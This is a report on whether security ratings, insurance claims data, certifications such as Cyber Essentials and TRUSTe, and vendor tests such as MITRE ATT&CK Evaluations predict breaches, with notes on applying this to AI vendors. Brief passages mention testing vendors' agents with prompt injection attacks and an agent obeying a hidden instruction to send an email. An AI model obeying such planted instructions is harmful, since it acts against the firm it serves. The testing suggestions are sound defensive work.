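Large firms have more systems to attack, and their breaches may also be more likely to become public. But a model based on size and sector can't help a buyer choose between two vendors of the same size in the same industry, so the rating could be more useful for that choice than a gain of 1.3 points suggests. To judge how useful, the buyer needs the rating's AUC among similar firms.

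The gap between good and bad ratings is wider in insurance claims. In *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched Bitsight ratings to 12,000 of its clients and counted their incidents from 2018 to 2021. Compared with firms rated 750 or more, those rated 650–700 were 1.5 times as likely to have an incident, those rated 500–650 were 3.2 times as likely, and those rated below 500 were 4.8 times as likely.

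Most of the worst-rated firms still had no incident in a given year. The average rate was 2.35% a year, and the best-rated group's rate must have been lower, because every other group did worse. The worst-rated group's rate was 4.8 times the best-rated group's, so it was at most about 11%.

The paper describes no adjustment for size or industry, so part of the gap may come from differences between the firms other than how well they run their security. The analysis covered the 12,000 organisations that Marsh McLennan could match, with fewer than 400 incidents among them. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* says the study compared 365,000 organisations, but that is the number in the file Bitsight supplied.

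Bitsight's overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor, behind four of its own components, because its formula gave those components too little weight. The best predictor was patching speed. Publishers of AI maturity models that combine several scores could make the same mistake. They could check their weights against claims, as Bitsight planned to do, but would then need new claims data to test the revised formula fairly.

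The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Faults in a firm's encryption settings correlated with ransomware in Bitsight's earlier work, but less strongly with the incidents in Marsh McLennan's claims. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used data on nearly 37,000 organisations from Bitsight, where Jacobs worked. It proposed measurements taken from outside an organisation as a way to assess security maturity, and linked risky services to infections with botnet software, which lets criminals control a computer remotely. A security team can often clean an infected laptop before the firm loses anything, so a score that predicts infections may not predict losses.

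Outside ratings also work badly for many small firms. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) explains that firms which rent servers from a cloud provider often have no internet addresses of their own to scan. Many AI start-ups are probably in this position. Sarabi and colleagues instead use a model based on the technologies on a firm's website, such as chat tools and advertising software, and report that it predicts breaches with high accuracy. Only 37 of the roughly 1,100 website features they collected concern security or privacy. The model may work because a firm's choice of web software reflects its general technical skill, or its size and line of business.

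### What insurers learn about individual controls

Maturity models ask about safeguards that outsiders usually can't see. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* comes closer to testing such questions. It compares clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US claims and incident notices, and calculates a ratio for each control:

ratio = incident rate without the control / incident rate with it

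| Control | Ratio | Firms that said they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that automatically enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The highest ratio is also one of the least certain, because only 4% of firms lacked the control. Suppose 1,000 firms had answered, so that 40 lacked the control, and 2% of the others had an incident. Four incidents among the 40 would give a ratio of 5, but two would give a ratio of 2.5.

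The two patching results give reason to doubt that the ratios measure each control's effect. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, so patching them quickly should matter more, but the ratio for patching critical flaws is lower. One explanation is that firms that quickly patch even the less urgent flaws are unusually well run, and their other good habits prevent some of the incidents. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, so the figures can't rule this out.

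*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes a similar puzzle about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The review cites Microsoft data in which multi-factor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. In Marsh McLennan's data, however, firms without it had only 1.44 times the incident rate of firms that used it for remote logins, administrators and critical data. Firms may leave some accounts unprotected, or attackers may get in by other routes. The review also cites a study in which ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication paid the ransom less often (69% against 81%). Multi-factor authentication doesn't help a firm restore its files, so it was probably a sign of a more mature firm.

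Yes-or-no questions have since become less informative, because a question can't distinguish between firms if nearly all of them answer yes. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reported that between 2023 and 2025, the share of firms with software that detects attacks on individual computers rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%.

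How thoroughly a firm uses a control still matters, but the effects are modest. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) links each additional 25% of computers covered by detection software to a 10% lower chance of a breach. Firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. From a starting rate of 5%, that would be a fall to about 4.4%. Rehearsals may reveal weaknesses that a firm then fixes, as Marsh McLennan believes, or firms that are already careful may rehearse more.

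The review likewise concludes that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one. An AI benchmark should therefore measure the share of a vendor's agents that have their own credentials, rather than whether the vendor has a credentials policy. Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry, which often has products to sell. But the two practices that did best in the review were reducing the number of exposed systems and patching quickly, and a firm's own IT staff can do much of both without buying anything.

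### Claims among firms with Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that certifies five basic technical controls. At the standard level, firms assess themselves and a certification body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing.

Supporters of Cyber Essentials cite very large reductions in insurance claims. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which a consultancy produced for the UK's technology department (DSIT), reports that certified firms made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified firms with the same insurance policy. Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials* gives a newer figure of 92%, from the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. She works for the National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency behind the scheme.

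The rise from 80% to 92% may reflect a difference of only a few claims, but Anne W doesn't give the number of claims. If 1,000 uncertified firms made 25 claims, 1,000 certified firms would have 80% fewer if they made five claims and 92% fewer if they made two.

Certified firms also differ from others in ways that could reduce claims. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* puts their number at just over 31,000, out of more than 5 million eligible organisations. In a government survey that DSIT cites, 66% of businesses using the scheme had a formal incident response plan, compared with 18% of other businesses. Certification may have prompted some of these plans, but many firms probably had one before they were certified.

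Many firms joined to meet a requirement, so an interest in security does not explain the whole difference. In DSIT's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 35% said their main reason for first joining was a contract requirement, and another 17% said a customer required it. Only 16% mainly wanted to improve their security.

Claim rates can also differ between firms that are breached equally often. The free policy covers only £25,000 and is limited to firms with a turnover under £20 million. Some certified firms told the evaluators that they already had larger policies elsewhere. If one of these firms is breached, it might claim from its other insurer and never appear in the scheme's figures.

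DSIT also cites a finding that the five controls deal with 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. According to the review of 18 studies, that research used four imaginary firms and a random sample of known vulnerabilities, and assumed that the firms patched on time. In practice, attackers choose the vulnerabilities that work best, and firms patch late.

I think Cyber Essentials probably reduces claims, since other studies support some of its controls, but by less than 80%. Insurers could get a better estimate from firms that had to certify to win a contract, by comparing the change in their claims after certification with the change at similar firms over the same years. They could also compare holders of the standard certificate with holders of Cyber Essentials Plus, which adds independent testing. If Plus holders of the same size and type made no fewer claims,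 the testing might not be worth its cost.

### When certified firms are worse than uncertified ones

A certificate can even mislead buyers. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against the results of automated tests by a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived, and it installed the site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware.

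Of 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices. A site with a bad reputation, or none, had a lot to gain from a seal, so if it could pass as easily as an honest site, it had more reason to pay. In Edelman's data, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. TRUSTe also had little reason to remove sites it had approved, because they paid it fees. It received 3,416 complaints over about three years and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

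TRUSTe's early members gave its seal a good name, and Microsoft and eBay displayed it. If visitors had learned to distrust the seal, sites would have lost their reason to buy it. By Edelman's measure, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. He judged all these sites by their recent behaviour, so the trend depends on the assumption that good sites stayed good.

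TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and didn't forbid a site from sending hundreds of emails a week. But many visitors probably read the seal as a general promise of good behaviour. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which may have given him an interest in showing that its tests were useful.

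BBBOnLine, a competing seal with more detailed checks, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the usual rate. The difference could be luck. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the seal was negative, though not statistically significant. The checks also caused long delays. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

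AI security schemes that accept self-assessments could attract weak vendors in the same way. A tester could use Edelman's method to find out, by running the same prompt injection attacks on agents from vendors with and without a badge and comparing failure rates among products with similar permissions.

### How much of this applies to AI

None of the studies above scored how well firms secure their AI. The SANS and Cloud Security Alliance maturity models both came out in May 2026, so nobody could yet have followed a firm's score on either one for a full year.

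If 5% of firms have an AI incident in a year and low scorers have twice the risk of high scorers, a study would need about 1,300 firms for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 1% have an incident, it would need about 7,000. A pool the size of BSIMM's, with 111 organisations, would be far too small.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. An agent might obey a hidden instruction to send an email but fail because it lacks permission. One firm would record this as an incident and another as a success for its safeguards. If an AI SOC product wrongly dismisses an alert and criminals then encrypt the customer's files, the insurer may record only the ransomware attack, not the product's mistake.

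Firms with better security may report more incidents because they detect a larger share of them. For example, a mature firm that has five incidents and detects 80% of them reports four, while a careless firm that has ten and detects 20% reports two. This problem affects insurance claims less because a firm is unlikely to overlook a large loss.

Exposure is harder to measure for AI agents than in ordinary security. A firm with 200 agents will probably have more incidents than one with two, even if it protects each agent better. Researchers would have to rely largely on firms' own counts of their agents, which are often incomplete. The underlying model may also change after the firm receives its score.

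Some of the general findings should carry over to AI vendors. Attackers can reach an AI vendor's data through an unpatched server, as they can at any other firm, so a poor outside rating is a reason to ask more questions. But an outside rating doesn't cover how a vendor's AI agent behaves. It also doesn't cover how often an AI SOC product's customers have breaches, which matters most to a buyer of that product.

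Insurers are in the best position to collect the missing data. Before a policy starts, they could record the client's maturity score and individual answers, who did the assessment, the client's size and sector, which AI products it uses, and what its AI agents are allowed to do. When a client makes a claim, the investigator would record whether an AI system caused the loss or failed to stop it, using the same definition for every claim. After two or three years, researchers could test whether the scores improve on a forecast of claims based on size, sector and number of AI agents.

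The same records could eventually be used to compare vendors directly, as insurers have already done for email. The review cites one insurer that found that 0.14% of firms using Microsoft's cloud service made claims, compared with 0.07% of those using Google's. But at rates this low, reliably detecting a twofold difference requires about 34,000 customers of each product, and few AI SOC vendors are likely to have that many. Several insurers would have to pool their claims, or also count serious attacks that a product missed but that didn't lead to a claim.

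An insurer could test whether raising a score prevents losses by offering a randomly chosen half of its clients free help with their weakest areas. If that half later made fewer claims than the other half, the help would be the likely reason, because the insurer chose who received the offer at random.

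## What happened to programmes that tested rival security products

Insurers may need years to collect enough claims to compare two vendors, but a tester can attack both vendors' products under the same conditions and publish the results within months. MITRE, the non-profit that helped design the first software maturity framework in the 1980s, has run such tests since 2019 through its ATT&CK Evaluations programme. The tests cover endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Thirty vendors took part in 2022, but only 11 did in 2025.

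MITRE didn't design these tests for AI SOC products, but several of the vendors now sell such products. Their behaviour is a good guide to how they might treat a shared AI benchmark.

### How MITRE stages an attack

ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of the methods real attackers use. For each round of tests, MITRE chooses one or more attacker groups and studies reports of their past intrusions. Trifiletti describes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* how MITRE's staff then rebuild the attackers' tools and break into a mock company's network in the same way. Security researchers call this adversary emulation.

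The tests take several days for each vendor. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that in 2024 MITRE began by recording which steps of the attack a product detected. The vendor then had a day to change the product's settings or add detection rules before a retest. Finally, MITRE tested whether the product could block attacks.

MITRE publishes the data for every participant but doesn't rank them or name a winner, and it emulates different attackers in each round. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that readers can compare products within a round but shouldn't treat the results as a trend over several years. A vendor that detects 75% of the attack steps one year and 90% the next may have improved, or it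 may have faced an easier attacker.

Vendors volunteer for the tests, and they paid for them in the two largest rounds, according to MITRE (2022) and MITRE (2023). They also know in advance roughly what the tests will cover. When MITRE (2024) invited entries that January, it said that the round would cover ransomware and North Korean attacks on Macs, and it published the results in December. Clancy sees the advance notice as a benefit because vendors can upgrade their products while they prepare. But a good result may show how well a vendor prepared for one group of attackers, while its customers face many others.

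### How data without a ranking turned into claims of 100%

MITRE divides each attack into small steps and records what the product showed at each one. The 2023 round had 143 steps. One common measure, visibility, counts every step the product detected in any form, even as a log line that raised no alert. Another, analytic coverage, counts only the steps the product also identified as suspicious. Sophos' *Results from the 2023 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations Round 5* reports visibility of 141 steps and analytic coverage of 140 for its product.

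That year Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) explains that CrowdStrike and Microsoft used the broader measure, so all three claims could be true.

A vendor can also choose whether to quote its result for the whole round or for one of the two scenarios, and from before or after the day for changing settings. Combined with the two measures, these choices give it twelve detection percentages to pick from. A vendor that missed a single step in one scenario can still advertise 100% in the other.

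A vendor can also lead with its detection results and put its protection results lower in the text. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR Delivers Unmatched 100% Detection in MITRE Evals 2024* (2024) reports further down that the product blocked eight of ten attack steps in the protection test. The company argues that the other two shouldn't count against it, because its product cut off one attack earlier than MITRE expected and immediately reversed the encryption in the other. A customer whose files were restored right away would probably agree, but if every vendor can adjust its own score, the published results are no longer comparable.

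Forrester, a research company that advises technology buyers, doubts that 100% is desirable. Some of the steps MITRE records, such as opening a command shell, are everyday tasks for administrators. A product that raised an alert each time would do well in the test but annoy its users. Forrester's Allie Mellen wrote that vendors who claim 100% are probably showing only their best results, using settings no customer would tolerate, or treating the exercise as a contest.

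### What changed when MITRE counted false alarms

In 2024 MITRE began to penalise this kind of tuning. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) says the detection tests included 20 harmless activities that products should ignore, and the protection tests included 30. MITRE also published the number of alerts each product raised.

According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that certain vendors had detected 100% of the attack but had a false-positive rate of 90%. If one in every 100 events that such a product examines belongs to an attack, the product flags that event and about 89 of the 99 harmless ones. Only 1.1% of its alerts would then be real, compared with 1% of events picked at random.

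Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation To The True Cost Of Alert* reports that one vendor raised over a million alerts in three scenarios. The number of alerts marked high or critical ranged from under 10 to over 5,000 across vendors. Forrester also estimated the cost of storing the alerts if LockBit, a type of ransomware, hit 10,000 computers. At $0.30 per gigabyte and one kilobyte per alert, the cost ranged from less than a cent to $471. These figures imply 2 alerts per computer for the products that raised the fewest and about 157,000 for the one that raised the most. A large company could easily afford to store that many alerts, but no security team could read them all.

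The new measures revealed differences between vendors with the same headline detection rate. In 2025 both CrowdStrike and Sophos reported 100% detection, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that CrowdStrike's product raised only a handful of alerts in each scenario, while Sophos' raised hundreds. Sophos' product may hide some of these from analysts by default, because many were of low or medium severity. But it also blocked legitimate activity in a test that contained no attacks, as did the products from Cybereason and Cynet. Cybereason's product had raised very few alerts in the detection tests, so a product that raises few alerts can still block legitimate activity.

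To count false alarms, a tester must also know which activity is harmless. In 2025, MITRE dropped one of its seven protection tests because the attack it covered, tampering with a company's login system, was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. Anyone who tests AI agents on realistic alerts will sometimes have the same trouble deciding which alerts are attacks.

Most vendors had previously entered an EDR tool, but in 2025 Trend Micro entered a combination of endpoint, network and cloud products, and Cyberani entered a managed service built on several tools. A customer who buys only Trend Micro's endpoint product can't assume it would match the combination's result.

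### From thirty vendors to eleven

The table combines MITRE's lists of participants with the detection results that Techzine and Palo Alto Networks report.

| Year | Attackers | Vendors | Detection results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | Turla | 30 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | LockBit, CL0P and North Korean groups | 19 | Below 50% for two-thirds of vendors |
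| 2025 | Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

Sources disagree about how many vendors took part in 2023. MITRE gives a total of 30 and names them all. Techzine and Palo Alto Networks' *ONLY Cortex Delivers 100% Protection and Detection in MITRE Engenuity* give 29. AMTSO's *MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluation* (2023), a record kept by a standards body for security testing, lists 31 because it adds Cisco. MITRE's list is the best evidence, but the fall in 2024 is large whichever figure is right.

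The jump in average scores between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show that products improved. If six of 19 vendors scored 95% and the other 13 scored 40%, the average would be 57%. If those 13 left, the average would rise to 95% without any change to a product. Techzine argues that results so close to the maximum make the test look outdated, since a good test should produce a wide range of scores.

The participating vendors also changed more than the totals show. Twelve of the 30 vendors on MITRE's 2023 list are missing from the list in MITRE (2024), and Cisco is new. Two of the twelve are Broadcom and VMware, although Broadcom now owns Carbon Black, the VMware business that took part in 2023. According to MITRE (2025), eight of the 19 vendors on the 2024 list returned for the next round, and Acronis, Cyberani and CrowdStrike joined them.

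CrowdStrike had missed only one year. A Reddit user who claimed to work there suggested that the 2024 test was due shortly after the company's faulty update caused a worldwide outage that July. If so, its absence was due to bad timing and showed little about the company's view of the test.

### Why three large vendors left in 2025

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks attracted the most attention because they announced that they were dropping out. Bitdefender, Check Point, Cisco and five others dropped out the same year with far less publicity.

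The three companies gave almost the same reason. In June, Selvaraj (2025) wrote in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that staying out would let Microsoft concentrate on its Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve its own security, and on new products. On 12 September, SentinelOne (2025) said that it wanted its engineers to work on customers' needs and its product plans. Palo Alto Networks said the same day that it would use its engineering and testing resources elsewhere.

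Clancy agrees that the test takes a lot of vendors' staff time, but that alone doesn't explain the timing. Microsoft started the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, took part in the 2024 round anyway and was still advertising its result that December. A heavy workload should also drive out small vendors before large ones, but in 2025 WatchGuard and WithSecure stayed while Microsoft and Cisco left. Palo Alto Networks said in the same statement that it was still taking part in numerous other tests, so it evidently had the staff for testing and must have decided that MITRE's test was no longer worth the effort.

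Clancy also concedes that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard. It was the first to include attacks on cloud systems, which Vishal Santharam of the software company ManageEngine calls "untested territory" for vendors. Some vendors also had reason to complain about the 2024 round. According to Techzine, missing one alert could count against a product twice, because it could also make the product fail a later step.

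Difficulty may explain why Palo Alto Networks left, even though it had detected every step in both 2023 and 2024, with no delays or changes to its settings. A vendor with two perfect results has little to gain from a third and could get bad headlines from a score of 95%. Leaving just before a harder round fits a wish to avoid embarrassment. It fits countersignalling less well, because two-thirds of the company's rivals had detected less than half of the steps in 2024, so a good result still set it apart.

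MITRE used to hold an annual forum where vendors helped to set the test's objectives. Clancy said in September 2025 that it "fell off over the last couple of years", so it faded at about the time that participation first dropped. The companies' 2025 plans can't explain that first drop. Vendors that had no chance to discuss the new false-alarm measures may have trusted them less. But the eight vendors that stayed had lost the forum too, so its absence can't have been decisive for everyone.

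Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, calls the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity and get little real security. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, made a similar complaint about distraction. CrowdStrike itself took part in 2025 and advertised the results. Vendors were already using the tests for publicity in 2022, when 30 of them took part, so the focus on publicity alone didn't drive them away. The publicity was probably worth less by 2025, because so many competitors could also claim 100% on some measure.

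Gofman adds that MITRE was under pressure from government budget cuts, which may have given some vendors a chance to withdraw. This could explain the timing in 2025 but not the larger fall a year earlier.

Forrester defended the evaluations after the 2025 round. It argues that security products are often opaque and that published test data makes them a little less so. It accepts that many security teams struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE won't say which outcomes are better. Forrester sells help with interpreting the results, so it benefits both from their publication and from their being hard to understand. But the figures on false alarms support its argument, since no vendor would have voluntarily disclosed that its product raised a million alerts.

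The departures probably had more than one cause. For the three large vendors, the most likely is that good results had lost much of their value while the risk of a bad one had grown. Their later choices are better evidence of their reasons than their announcements. A vendor that left because testing took too much time would presumably avoid other demanding tests too, but Palo Alto Networks has already joined one.

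### MITRE's plans for 2026

MITRE promised to bring back the vendor forum for 2026. In February it also set up a council of people from government, industry and academia. The council advises on matters such as methodology, quality standards and the programme's long-term survival, according to MITRE's *ATT&CK Advisory Council* (2026).

The test is changing too. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised a 2026 round with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A single scoring method would leave vendors fewer percentages to choose from. It would also make vendors easy to rank, even if MITRE didn't publish a ranking, and those near the bottom would have more reason not to take part.

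At least one company, the managed security provider Field Effect (2026), has announced that it will take part in MITRE's 2026 evaluations. It says that it took part in 2024 and provided useful detections for 100% of the attack steps. MITRE's list for the 2024 enterprise round doesn't include Field Effect, so that result must come from a different MITRE evaluation, and buyers can't compare it with the enterprise results. MITRE published its last two enterprise rounds in the second week of December. If it does so again, the 2026 results should show then whether the large vendors have returned.

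### A rival test in London

On 15 September 2026 the British testing company SE Labs launched PIVOT, a six-month programme. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. Broadcom, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks missed MITRE's 2025 round. Neither Microsoft nor SentinelOne is on the list, though more vendors may have joined without an announcement.

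SE Labs' hackers began attacking the products in July and planned to finish in October. They imitate known criminal and state-backed groups and take each attack as far as they can after the first break-in. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* says testers measure what a product blocks and detects, how far the attacker gets, and how well defenders could investigate afterwards. These measures distinguish a product that stops an intruder at the first computer from one that notices the intruder but lets the attack spread. The investigation measure also resembles the work of AI SOC products.

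PIVOT differs from MITRE's test mainly in its secrecy. SE Labs publishes its method in advance but doesn't disclose which groups it is imitating until testing ends. Vendors know when the testing period starts and ends but not when the attacks will come. SE Labs also encourages them to configure their products as a typical customer would, with "no artificial setups allowed". A vendor can still prepare in general for well-known groups, as its customers would want.

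Vendors see their results before the public does. SE Labs says this helps them find and fix weaknesses. It may also let them correct factual errors, such as a sensor that SE Labs installed wrongly. But seeing results early could undermine the comparison if a vendor with a poor result could then withdraw. In its account of the pilot, SE Labs promises that "the full results from all vendors" will be public. That promise will be most useful if it also covers any vendor that withdraws.

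The pilot was private, and its participants included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro. A private pilot helps the tester find faults in a new method and lets each vendor learn how it is likely to do before deciding whether to enter the public test. Cisco and Trend Micro aren't among the vendors named for the public round. They may have taken part without being named or had other priorities, and outsiders can't tell whether their pilot results affected the decision.

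Before publication, analysts at Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence and add their own interpretation. SE Labs' chief executive, Simon Edwards, says buyers won't have to take the company's conclusions on trust. The analysts could catch a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, or a product that SE Labs judged more strictly than rival products, but they are less likely to notice an attack that SE Labs should have tried and didn't. SE Labs hasn't said in its announcements who pays for PIVOT. Buyers may want to ask about this, and whether every vendor pays the same, before the results appear in January 2027.

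### NSS Labs and the right to publish

MITRE and SE Labs both announced voluntary programmes for vendors. NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, was also willing to publish results for vendors that objected, and its disputes show how hard that can be.

In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS in a federal court in Delaware to stop it from publishing a test of Falcon, CrowdStrike's main product. CrowdStrike had earlier paid NSS for a private test and was unhappy with how NSS carried it out. It said NSS then obtained Falcon through a reseller for the public test, breaching licence terms that forbade such use. The judge refused to block publication, and NSS released its results, which rated Falcon poorly.

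In September 2018 NSS filed an antitrust suit in a federal court in California against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testing labs. AMTSO had adopted a testing standard that year. Under the standard, a lab tells vendors about a test in advance, shares its plan and gives them a chance to comment. NSS alleged that the vendors had agreed not to deal with labs that didn't follow the standard, and that they used licence terms to prevent tests they hadn't approved.

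CrowdStrike and NSS settled in May 2019. NSS withdrew its results for Falcon, saying that its test was incomplete and that it hadn't properly switched on the product's ability to block attacks. In December 2019 NSS dropped its case against the other defendants, so its claim that the vendors had broken antitrust law never went to trial. NSS closed in October 2020, blaming the pandemic.

NSS's retraction supports the vendors' argument that a lab working without a vendor's help can set up a product badly and then publish a misleading result. This risk is greater with AI agents, whose performance can change with a paragraph of instructions. But NSS also had a good point about licences. If a vendor can forbid any test it hasn't approved, buyers will see only tests that the vendor expects to do well in.

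A vendor needs to check the settings before a test and reply to the findings afterwards, but it can do both without a veto over publication. AMTSO's procedure can work this way. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) publicly records a test of products from Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and more than a dozen others, and includes a statement from the lab. Vendors that belong to a standards body can still vote for rules that make tests slower or easier, so buyers and labs need enough votes to stop them.

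Before signing a contract for an AI SOC product, a large buyer could ask the vendor to delete any licence clause that forbids testing the product or publishing the results. A vendor would find it harder to refuse a national health service than a customer with 50 staff.

### Who pays and who can leave

MITRE depends on companies that can leave at any time. Clancy says that 12 to 15 people work on the evaluations. If vendors' fees had to cover those salaries, each of 30 vendors would pay for about half a salary. With 11 vendors, each would have to pay for more than one, so MITRE would have to raise its fees, find other money or do less. Higher fees would drive out more vendors. An organiser in this position has a reason to make the next test easier, even if it never intends to favour anyone.

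Gartner avoids this problem in its Magic Quadrant, a widely read comparison of vendors in a market. It includes every vendor that meets its criteria, whether or not the vendor cooperates. Vendors sometimes say they have withdrawn, and Gartner replies that this is impossible. Gartner can include vendors that don't cooperate because it relies on research rather than staged attacks. A tester needs a working copy of the product and, if it runs on the vendor's servers, also needs the vendor to leave the account open.

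AV-Comparatives, another testing company, makes it easy for vendors to enter. Nine products earned a certificate in its 2026 EDR detection test. AAP's *Nine Enterprise Security Solutions Certified in AV-Comparatives 2026 EDR Detection Validation Test* says that AV-Comparatives publicly names only certified products and gives the others private feedback. A vendor that fails therefore loses only its time and any fee. Buyers can trust that the nine passed, but they can't tell whether a product missing from the list failed or never entered. Palo Alto Networks, one of the nine, cited an earlier AV-Comparatives certificate when it left MITRE's test.

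Signing a public statement is easier still. In August 2026 more than 200 signatories endorsed three measures in the Collective Cyber Defense letter. The letter set no targets or deadlines that signatories could miss, so their number is weak evidence that competitors would accept a shared test. The 11 vendors in MITRE's 2025 round took a much greater risk, since anyone can look up what their products missed.

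An organiser could keep participation voluntary but limit when vendors may leave. Under MITRE's approach, vendors learn about the attackers before the test, so one with a weak Mac product could have skipped 2024 and returned in 2025. Its public record would then contain only the rounds that suited it. To prevent this, MITRE could ask vendors to sign up for three rounds at once, before it names any of the attackers. The results would list a vendor that left early as withdrawn, with the date. Some vendors would refuse these terms, and the first round might have fewer than 11 participants. But buyers could tell whether a vendor had never entered or had left after learning which attackers it would face.
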